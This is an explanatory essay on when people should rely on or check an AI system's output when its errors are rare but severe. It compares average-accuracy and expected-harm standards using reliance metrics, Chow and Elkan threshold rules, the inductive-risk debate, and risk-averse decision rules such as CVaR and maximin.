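# Appropriate Reliance on AI When Failures Are Rare but Severe

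## What is appropriate reliance, and why do rare severe failures complicate it?

Appropriate reliance means acting on an AI system's output when that is the better choice, and not otherwise. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers now apply it to doctors who read AI diagnoses, programmers who accept generated code, and people who ask chatbots questions. Over-reliance is following the AI when one should not, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when one should follow it.

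Most experimenters take "better" to mean "correct", so people should follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Decision theory instead compares the expected harm of each choice. The two standards mostly agree if a system's mistakes are all about equally harmful. They diverge for a system that is right almost every time and does most of its damage through a few grave mistakes.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

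In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary. They sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of a machine that would have helped. Abuse is the work of designers and managers, who automate a job without regard for what this does to the people left in it. Rarity already had a place in this account. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers invite when they set an alarm's sensitivity without asking how often the dangerous condition occurs. (If a house catches fire once in a century, even a good smoke detector will ring mostly for toast.)

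*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, examines why people rely on machines too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See explain such mistakes partly by trust, which they define as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust makes reliance more likely, but so do other factors such as workload, lack of time, and doubts about one's own ability.

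Trust and reliance can therefore differ. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence play a part. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), leaving more than four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Surveys of how much users trust a system are weak evidence of how they will act on its next answer.

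In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) propose treating distrust as a separate dimension from trust. A person could then have high levels of both, using what a system offers while watching for its risks. They acknowledge that few researchers have tested the idea, but combining the two seems roughly the right attitude toward a system that is usually right and occasionally disastrous.

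"Calibration" can describe a model's confidence or a person's trust. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it marks as 90% certain are right. A person's trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. Either can hold without the other, since a model may attach accurate probabilities that nobody reads. Even both together may not be enough. If a model is right 99.9% of the time and marks every answer as 99.9% certain, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is the trust of a user who believes the figure, but the user still doesn't know which answers to doubt. Lee and See call what is missing resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity is whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or just to the system as a whole.

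### How experimenters score reliance

The usual experiment uses a design from research on human advice. A participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the participant's first answer matched the AI's, because those cases don't show whether the participant relied on the AI or on themselves. In a task with two possible answers, that leaves four outcomes.

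| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two ratios come out of these counts:

- Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)
- Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

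Appropriate reliance can be measured with two rates, each running from 0 to 1. The first is how often people who started out wrong accepted good advice. The second, self-reliance, is how often people who started out right resisted bad advice. Neither means much alone, because a participant who ignored the AI completely would score a perfect 1 on self-reliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that a test of whether workers catch an AI's errors must also test whether they leave its correct output alone.

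Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants took good advice in about 30% of the cases where they needed it, and resisted bad advice in about 72%. When the display also highlighted the words the AI had based its verdict on, the first figure rose to 39% and the second barely changed. Results differ so much across tasks that it is hard to name a typical rate of over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that answered questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to correct a wrong answer, and gave up a right answer for bad advice 1.7% of the time. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice in about 38% to 40% of trials.

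The ratios count every case equally, however much a mistake would have mattered. That is reasonable enough for hotel reviews, and participants likewise earned a flat 12 cents for each correct decision. The experimenters also picked the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time, although the underlying model was 86% accurate. If the AI had erred once in a thousand cases, 200 people judging 16 reviews each would have seen about three pieces of bad advice in total. An experiment like this needs frequent errors to measure how people respond to bad advice, so it provides little evidence about how they behave when errors are rare.

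The alternatives have the same gap. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the ratios above. Another ten used an older scheme that ignores people's first answers and measures only whether they followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. The remaining two measured whether the AI's influence improved or worsened people's decisions. All three schemes sort cases by right and wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, who seldom had anything to lose.

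Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, identify further problems in judging reliance on chatbots. A conversation has no single moment of decision, an answer can be partly right, and career advice can't be checked against a known correct answer. They suggest counting reliance as appropriate if the user got the result they wanted. This test accounts for consequences, but only in hindsight. When severe failures are rare, careless reliance nearly always ends well, so the test would usually count it as appropriate.

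Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, come closer to a standard that someone could apply beforehand. They compare real participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks, case by case, whichever answer (the human's or the AI's) has the higher expected payoff. They divide the participants' shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. When they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test, they found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this reduced their payoff very little. The large loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The framework allows any payoffs, so one mistake can count 2,000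 times as much as another, but in the paper's worked illustration every correct decision earns the same 50 cents.

### Expected harm, and two systems compared

Four quantities make the harm standard exact. The failure probability, p, is the chance that the AI's output in a given case, or kind of case, is wrong in a particular way. Severity, L, is the loss if that failure goes uncorrected. Expected harm is p × L, summed over the different kinds of failure. The burden of checking, c, is the time, money or delay a check requires. Because checks miss some failures, the catch rate, d, is the share that a check finds and corrects. A check therefore reduces expected harm by d × p × L, and it is worth doing when that reduction is larger than c.

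Now suppose that two systems each handle 100,000 cases and that nobody checks their output.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Errors that cost 1 unit | 95 | 499 |
| Errors that cost 2,000 units | 5 | 1 |
| Total harm | 10,095 units | 2,499 units |
| Harm per case | 0.101 units | 0.025 units |

In this invented example, System A makes a fifth as many errors as System B but does four times the harm. The result depends on how severe the grave errors are. System B does less harm only if a grave error is more than 101 times as harmful as a minor one. Below that ratio, the more accurate system is also the safer one, and accuracy is a good guide. But the ratio can easily be higher, since a tenfold overdose is surely more than 101 times as harmful as a typing error in a medical note.

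In the same example, a reviewer can score well on a reliance ratio and still let through most of the harm. Suppose two reviewers of System A would each have answered every case correctly alone. The first overrides all 95 minor errors but accepts the five grave ones, scoring 0.95 on relative self-reliance and letting through 10,000 units of harm. The second catches only the five grave errors, scoring 0.05 and letting through 95 units.

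Schemmer and colleagues consider an AI whose errors are random, with no pattern that anyone could learn to spot. They conclude that people should always follow such an AI if it performs better on average than they do, and never if it performs worse. The argument is sound whether performance means correct answers or expected harm, but the two measures can lead to opposite advice. Suppose a clerk with System B's record must decide whether to follow System A. If performance means correct answers, the clerk should always follow System A, which quadruples the harm. If it means expected harm, the clerk should never follow System A.

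Volume also matters, because total expected harm is the expected harm per case multiplied by the number of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate through better screening while AI-assisted development triples the applications it receives. Harmful approvals rise by half, even though each review is more accurate.

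### What rarity adds

The comparison assumed that the failure rates were known. In practice someone has to estimate them, which is difficult because grave failures are so rare. A trial of 1,000 cases would show no grave errors from System A about 95% of the time, and none from System B about 99% of the time. Even the full run of 100,000 cases gives only weak evidence that one system is more dangerous than the other. If two equally dangerous systems produced six grave errors between them, chance alone would produce a split of five to one or wider over a fifth of the time. AI agents, which carry out long series of actions, are even harder to test. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance, and most organisations that deploy them could not afford reliable test coverage.

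People also stop looking for failures when they rarely find any. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, remarked that users of nearly accurate systems become less suspicious over time, although the systems can still make very big errors. That is one person's impression, but *Flow-by-Flow* cites research finding that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Reviewers may not realize they are missing anything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while they overlooked silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them. So the share of failures that reviewers catch may fall as failures become rarer. If a system's failure probability halves while its reviewers go from catching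 80% of failures to 60%, as much harm gets through as before.

Finally, an average doesn't show which cases carry the most risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by just 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Averages can be far more misleading when failures are severe. System A's five severe errors, one in every 20,000 cases, cause 99% of its harm. Suppose that all five fall among 1,000 cases of a recognisable kind, such as doses for children, and that the minor errors fall elsewhere. The expected harm from relying on System A is then 10 units for each of those 1,000 cases and about a thousandth of a unit for each of the other 99,000. The overall average of 0.1 units understates the first figure and overstates the second, each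 by a factor of about 100.

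## Should reliance follow average accuracy or expected harm?

Reliance should follow expected harm. Average accuracy helps to estimate that harm, but it is enough on its own only when every error does the same amount of harm. For a system as accurate as System A, expected harm can justify fewer checks than a cautious manager would order.

### When a check pays for itself

A check pays, as explained above, when the harm it prevents, d × p × L, is larger than its cost, c. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the reliance threshold, the failure probability at which the best choice changes from relying to checking:

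p* = c ÷ (d × L)

Suppose that a check catches every failure and its burden is equivalent to half a unit of harm. If an error does 2,000 units of harm, checking is worthwhile when more than 1 in 4,000 outputs contain one. For an error that does 1 unit of harm, such as a typing error, the threshold is 1 in 2. A less thorough check raises the threshold because it prevents less harm. If reviewers catch only 60% of the grave errors, the threshold for those errors rises to 1 in 2,400, so managers are wrong to respond to sloppy reviewing by ordering more of it. The burden of checking should also include any harm that reviewers do by overturning correct output.

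System A's expected loss from all its errors is about 0.10 units a case. If a check costs 0.5 units, checking all 100,000 cases costs 50,000 units and saves only 10,095, even if reviewers catch every error. A manager who wanted as few errors as possible would check everything and end up nearly 40,000 units worse off. Checking everything would make sense only if a check cost less than about 0.10 units, or if a grave error caused a loss of about 10,000 units instead of 2,000. Unless someone can identify the risky cases beforehand, the manager should leave System A's output unchecked, or drop the system if another option does less harm.

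Expected harm per case is the error rate multiplied by the average severity of an error, or 0.001 × 101 = 0.101 units for System A and 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 units for System B. Ranking the systems by accuracy is therefore certain to match ranking them by expected harm only if their errors are equally severe on average. Even then, accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to check an output. At an error rate of 1%, a perfect check with a burden of one unit is justified only if the average error causes more than 100 units of harm.

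### Chow's and Elkan's versions of the rule

Engineers have used this kind of rule for decades. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studied pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. A rejected input usually goes to a person or a slower procedure, which takes extra time or effort. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects an input when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. If an error is 50 times as bad as a rejection, the system should answer only when it is at least 98% sure. This is the checking rule with a perfect check. The option to reject matters most in safety-critical work, where, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, estimating when a model errs can be as important as its average performance.

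Chow's rule in its basic form assigns the same loss to every error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, let the losses differ. Suppose a false alarm adds a loss of F compared with the right decision, and a miss adds a loss of M. The best policy is then to act as if the danger is real once its probability reaches F ÷ (F + M). Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if F and M are equal. The checking rule follows from the same formula. Here F is c, the loss from an unneeded check, and M is d × L − c, the net benefit forgone by not checking a faulty output, so the threshold is c ÷ (d × L).

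Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve credit card purchases. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the full amount, while approving a genuine one earns it 2%. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 purchase only if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but it should refuse a $1,000 purchase if the chance is above about 4%. Most of the customers it refuses near the 4% threshold will be honest, so refusing them lowers the bank's accuracy but raises its expected profit.

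### The case for average accuracy

Accuracy is easier to measure than harm. Anyone with a set of cases and their correct answers can count errors, but totaling harm requires someone to judge how many typing errors equal an overdose. Whoever sets that number can decide whether System A or System B ranks higher, and vendors have a stake in the result.

Even people with no stake in the outcome make mistakes with severity weights. Elkan criticises a cost table published with a dataset of German loan applications. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry. A bank with one applicant in each of the table's four categories would lose 4 units, while a bank that made four good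 loans would gain 4. The difference is 8 units, but the table gives 6. This error doesn't change whom the bank should lend to (anyone with less than a one-in-six chance of default), but it would distort a comparison between two systems that handled different applicants.

The better argument for following average accuracy comes from research on clinical and statistical prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas, and the formula did at least as well in every one. By 1996 there were 136 such studies, and no more than 5% of them favoured the clinicians, according to Meehl's preface from that year, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

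Clinicians had long objected that a frequency describes a group, not an individual patient. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. He will either reoffend or not, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could predict which. Meehl agreed that every case is unique. But nobody knows all the causes, and ignoring the frequency doesn't reveal them.

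People could follow the formula and override it only when they know better. Meehl allowed for this with his "broken leg" exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, a neighbour who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. But people make such exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), concluded that people who are allowed to override an accurate formula usually do worse than the formula alone. A reviewer who worries about rare disasters seems likely to make the same mistake.

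### The case for expected harm

Those studies mostly compared how often predictions were right. Overriding a formula can make a person less accurate and still reduce harm. If reviewers wrongly overturn ten correct outputs for every grave error they catch, the overrides reduce harm overall as long as one grave error does more harm than ten wrongful overrides. Defenders of formulas reply that designers can build the harm from each kind of error into the formula, and that anyone who thinks clinicians weigh these harms better should produce the evidence. That seems right, but a formula built that way already follows expected harm.

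When a doctor's opinion is combined with an AI's, the more accurate rule can also be the more harmful one. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analyse two rules in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Under the first, a patient counts as ill only if the doctor and the AI both think so. Under the second, either opinion is enough. Requiring agreement tends to be more accurate when the disease is rare, because it reduces false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, and that the doctor and the AI are each right about 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, with independent mistakes. On average, requiring agreement would then miss 19 ill patients and cause 99 false alarms, while accepting either opinion would miss one ill patient and cause 1,881 false alarms. The second rule makes far more errors, but it does less expected harm if missing an ill patient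 is more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

| Rule | Missed cases | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI alone | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Both must agree | 19 | 99 | 118 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1,881 | 1,882 |

Treating a case as positive when either opinion flags it produces sixteen times as many errors as requiring both to flag it. But it does less harm overall if a missed case is more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Nobody would accept that tradeoff for a runny nose, but many people would for a treatable cancer with a cheap follow-up test.

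Average accuracy is also too coarse for deciding whom to follow in a given case. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that no rule using only the overall accuracy of the person and the AI can generally do better than both. A team improves on its members when one corrects the other's mistakes, which requires knowing something about the case, such as the broken leg. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which a large advantage for the AI can reduce people's corrections. A team that defers to the more accurate party can therefore miss the few corrections it most needs.

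Some researchers conclude that reducing over-reliance should come first, because following bad advice does more damage than ignoring good advice. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, call following wrong advice a safety-critical outcome. They showed 61 community health workers in rural India chatbot answers with the same medical content in different voices. The workers preferred answers that told stories about fellow workers, but often followed these answers even when the advice was wrong. They liked answers in the health department's voice least, but were better at judging whether those answers were correct.

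Their main score doesn't reflect that priority, however. It is the share of correct advice workers followed minus the share of incorrect advice they followed. A worker who follows 90% of good advice and 40% of bad advice scores 0.5, and so does one who follows 60% and 10%. *AI, Take the Wheel*, by contrast, recommends designing against under-reliance, because its quiz teams missed good advice at about 2.3 times the rate at which they followed bad advice. If opportunities for the two mistakes were equally common, over-reliance would become the priority once following bad advice did more than 2.3 times as much harm as missing good advice.

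Either over-reliance or under-reliance can be the more harmful mistake. A woman with pre-eclampsia may die if a health worker over-relies on a chatbot by following its wrong advice to keep her at home, or under-relies on it by dismissing its correct advice to refer her. Preventing over-reliance should take priority where the AI's worst mistakes are false reassurances and its correct warnings are hard to ignore. In other settings, preventing under-reliance can take priority.

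How much a person relies on AI also depends on whose losses they count. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or make the effort to solve the problem alone. The person accepts unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than some margin. That margin is the effort, measured in the same units as the losses, divided by what the person gains from being right instead of wrong. This is the checking rule with the person's private stakes in place of L. If the effort is as bad as losing half a unit and a reviewer stands to lose 5 units from a mistake, the reviewer will accept the AI's answer even when they are almost ten percentage points more likely to be right alone. If the reviewer counted the patient's loss of 2,000 units instead, the margin would be 0.025 percentage points. A reviewer can therefore act rationally given their own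 stakes and still rely on the AI far too much for the patient's good.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the cost of being wrong

Philosophers of science had a version of this dispute in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of error. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how certain the Manhattan Project's scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously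 considered the question in those terms.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that the stakes matter but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample of polio vaccine make it very probable that the whole lot is free of live virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet to vaccinate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to vaccinate children. If a scientist declares the lot safe, the doctor may use it on children despite the risk. If the scientist applies the doctor's stricter standard to everyone, the vet loses a vaccine that is safe enough for monkeys. Jeffrey proposed that scientists report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each decide.

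The developer of an AI system is often in the position of Jeffrey's scientist. A speech recognition system may take the minutes of a meeting in one office and a doctor's prescriptions in another, and no single confidence threshold suits both. If the system reported a probability, each office could set its own threshold. Jeffrey's argument thus suggests that users should estimate p from accuracy data, then act on expected harm by choosing a threshold that reflects how severe an error would be.

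Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that reporting that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p, which again requires deciding how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable. He also admitted that science doesn't look much like his account of it. For example, textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them probabilities.

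Later philosophers call the possibility of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Betz, in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013), sided broadly with Jeffrey, arguing that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions if they state their uncertainties openly and word their findings carefully. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), had already argued that the stakes matter earlier, when scientists choose methods and describe borderline data. Her example was research on dioxin and cancer, where more false positives lead to needless regulation and more false negatives lead to public health harm. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), argued that advisers cannot avoid value judgements when they put their results into a form policymakers can use. Hicks, Magnus and Wright, in *Inductive risk, science, and values*,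 add that no formal method can settle every trade-off in research, and think it best to make the value judgements openly.

Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025) disagree. In *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, they argue that the argument from inductive risk shows only that science is fallible, which was already known. They also expect social values to make the problem worse, because evidence can eventually settle many scientific disagreements but not disagreements about values.

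For AI, Jeffrey's division of labour seems the right aim, but Douglas has identified where it is most likely to fail. Before a model produces any probability, someone has decided which outputs count as errors and how to label doubtful scans. A developer who labels every doubtful scan as cancer has already made a judgement about severity, and a hospital that sees only the final percentages cannot undo it.

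### Keeping beliefs and stakes apart in practice

Developers can avoid some of this mixing. They often change the proportions of the training data to make a standard learning algorithm more sensitive to harmful misses, and Elkan proved a formula for the right proportions. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, a case should be flagged when its probability of being dangerous is at least 1 in 11, and a developer can reproduce that threshold by keeping only one in ten of the harmless examples. But if 1% of the original cases were dangerous, about 9% of the remaining ones are, so the trained model's probabilities will be too high for real use. A hospital that then applied its own low threshold would count the severity twice. Elkan recommends leaving the training data alone, estimating the probabilities, and considering the harm of each error only when choosing what to do.

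Language models can also confuse how likely an event is with how much is at stake. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on 200 cases from fields such as medicine, finance and education. Each model first read the facts of a case and estimated the probability of an event. It then read the same facts along with the penalty for each mistake, and gave both a probability and a decision. In one case, the penalty was 100 units for giving a student unneeded support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so a model should have chosen support if it put the probability of dropping out above 9.1%. Its probability estimate should have stayed the same, because only the penalties were new.

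The models failed in both ways. Their probabilities shifted when costs were introduced, and their decisions often didn't follow from the probabilities they had just given. Yamin and colleagues then trained them on examples that paired each model's original probability with the decision it implied. This made the models much more coherent, even in fields left out of the training. The result concerns small models, and earlier tests had found the most advanced ones fairly coherent, though imperfect. Users still have reason to be careful, because if a model raises its estimate of danger when the prompt mentions a possible death, a user who also applies a strict threshold will count the severity twice, as the hospital did.

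Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text. A coherent model should then have given a probability and declined to decide. Training taught models to notice when a cost was missing, but they became worse at deciding when both were present. Using separate models for the two tasks gave the best overall results for five of the six models tested. Jeffrey's view seems to support the first model's approach of reporting a probability and refusing to act without knowing the stakes.

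People also have difficulty turning probabilities into decisions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an online experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be rearrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. When both tasks were scored on the same payoff scale, participants did better at estimating probabilities than at making the prediction. Fogliato and colleagues had also found that participants didn't translate their estimates into predictions uniformly. It may therefore help to ask people for a probability and then apply an agreed threshold to reach a decision, although one online experiment is weak evidence for changing how a hospital works.

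Any such threshold also depends on good probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong. The paper reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. Severe failures make the problem worse because their thresholds are so low. With a threshold of 1 in 4,000, mistaking a risk of 1 in 2,000 for one of 1 in 10,000 reverses the decision but would barely change any measure of accuracy.

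### Scoring people against a stated payoff

Guo and colleagues apply the same separation to the measurement of reliance. They object that the usual correctness standard combines two tasks, judging how likely the AI is to be right and choosing what to do about it, and that the standard can lead to contradictions. When a person and an AI together do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet experimenters who examined such teams often found that most of the losses came from accepting bad advice, which they counted as over-reliance.

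To separate reliance loss from discrimination loss, Guo and colleagues take the cases where the participant and the AI disagree and work out the best possible result for someone who follows the AI in the same number of those cases as the participant did. The reliance loss is the gap between this result and the ideal decision-maker's, and the discrimination loss is the gap between this result and the participant's own. Changing the payoffs can change which loss is larger. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree about 100 prescriptions, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right about all 90 adult doses and 8 of the 10 child doses. Wrongly overriding it causes 1 unit of harm for an adult and 10 for a child, mostly through delay, but following it when it gets a child's dose wrong causes 2,000. The reviewer follows the AI on 90 prescriptions, including all the child doses, and overrides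 it on 10 adult ones.

| | One point per correct answer | Harm in units |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 98 points | 80 |
| Best result when following the AI 90 times | 92 points | 80 |
| The reviewer | 88 points | 4,010 |
| Reliance loss | 6 points | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 4 points | 3,930 |

If every correct answer earns a point, the reviewer should ideally always follow the AI, which is more often than they do now. If the score also counts harm, the reviewer already follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but in the wrong cases. Training reviewers to trust the AI more would therefore raise their accuracy without reducing overdoses.

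Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that they would have done better by always following it, and even an ideal decision-maker could have gained little by consulting the human answers. Reliance loss was similar whether participants were told the AI's accuracy or saw the words behind its verdict highlighted, but discrimination loss was smaller when they were told its accuracy.

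These estimates probably make the participants look worse than they were. The ideal decision-maker in the main analysis learns from the experiment's own data, and because many cases are unique, it can in effect memorise the right choices. Guo and colleagues confirmed their conclusions with a coarser version that avoids this. A harder problem is that the researcher has to supply the payoff. If participants care about different consequences, a choice that makes sense to them will look like a loss. Scoring the reviewer in the example requires someone to decide that one overdose is as bad as 200 delayed prescriptions for children.

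## Is expected harm enough when the worst outcome is catastrophic?

Expected harm (p × L) is usually enough when losses are recoverable and independent, because they average out over many cases. But a catastrophe may happen only once and leave nobody able to make up for the loss. Decision theorists have proposed several other rules for such cases, most of them more cautious than expected harm and one less cautious. None is a better general rule, but they help show where expected harm needs correcting.

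Suppose an AI writes new settings for a hospital's drug pumps. A manual check would catch any fault but counts as a loss of 1 unit. Without the check, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the pumps overdose 400 patients. If each overdose counts as a loss of 2,000 units, the total loss would be 800,000 units. Skipping the check therefore has an expected loss of 0.8 units, so a hospital that minimises expected harm should skip it.

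### Averaging the worst cases

Financial analysts often measure bad outcomes separately from average ones. One measure, value at risk, is the loss that only a chosen fraction of outcomes exceed. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) criticises it for ignoring how bad those outcomes are. The hospital's value at risk at the 1% level is zero, whether a fault would harm four patients or 400.

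Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR = the minimum, over all values of t, of t + E[(X − t)⁺] ÷ α

Here X is the uncertain loss, E is the expected value, and (X − t)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a cut-off t, or zero if it doesn't. With α at 1%, the minimum for the pumps is at t = 0 and equals 0.8 ÷ 0.01, or 80 units. That is far more than the 1 unit a check costs, so the hospital should check.

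A simpler definition averages all losses at or above the value at risk. The hospital's value at risk is zero, so this average includes every outcome and again equals the expected loss of 0.8. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that the simpler definition works only for losses that vary continuously, which losses from rare disasters seldom do.

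The best argument for CVaR is that an institution has to survive its bad years, and an average over all years doesn't show how bad those are. Managers can also add up the CVaR figures for separate departments without understating the combined risk, which isn't always true of value at risk. CVaR's weakness is that someone has to choose α. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary expected loss, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible loss. The hospital should check the pumps at any α below 80%, but in a different example the decision could easily depend on whether α was 1% or 5%.

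### Giving the worst outcome more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility builds caution into how a person combines outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) motivates the theory with an example about coffee. Two people each prefer a guaranteed cup to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares more about being sure of some coffee. Ordinary expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by giving the second cup less value.

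Buchak adds a risk function, r. For a gamble with two outcomes, where q is the probability of the better one:

Risk-weighted utility = u(worse) + r(q) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r gives less weight to the better outcome, for example r(q) = q². With more than two outcomes, the formula adds each further improvement, weighted by r applied to the chance of doing at least that well. Skipping the pump check then has a value of −800,000 + 0.999999² × 800,000, or about −1.6, so the hospital should check. The margin is much smaller than under CVaR because squaring roughly doubles the weight of a very rare disaster, while averaging over the worst 1% of cases multiplies it by 100.

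The Allais paradox gives some support to Buchak's approach. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But they also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums can justify both preferences. Defenders of expected utility reply that winning nothing is worse when it comes with regret at having turned down a certain million. They could treat the pumps similarly by counting 400 simultaneous overdoses as more than 400 times as bad as one.

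Critics also object that people who follow rules like Buchak's may abandon their plans halfway, and may turn down information that takes no money or effort to get. The second objection is a problem for using such a rule to decide when to check an AI's output, because checking is a way of getting information.

### Preparing for the worst

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. Under this rule, the hospital should check the pumps even if a fault would mean a loss of only 2 units. Few people defend maximin as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

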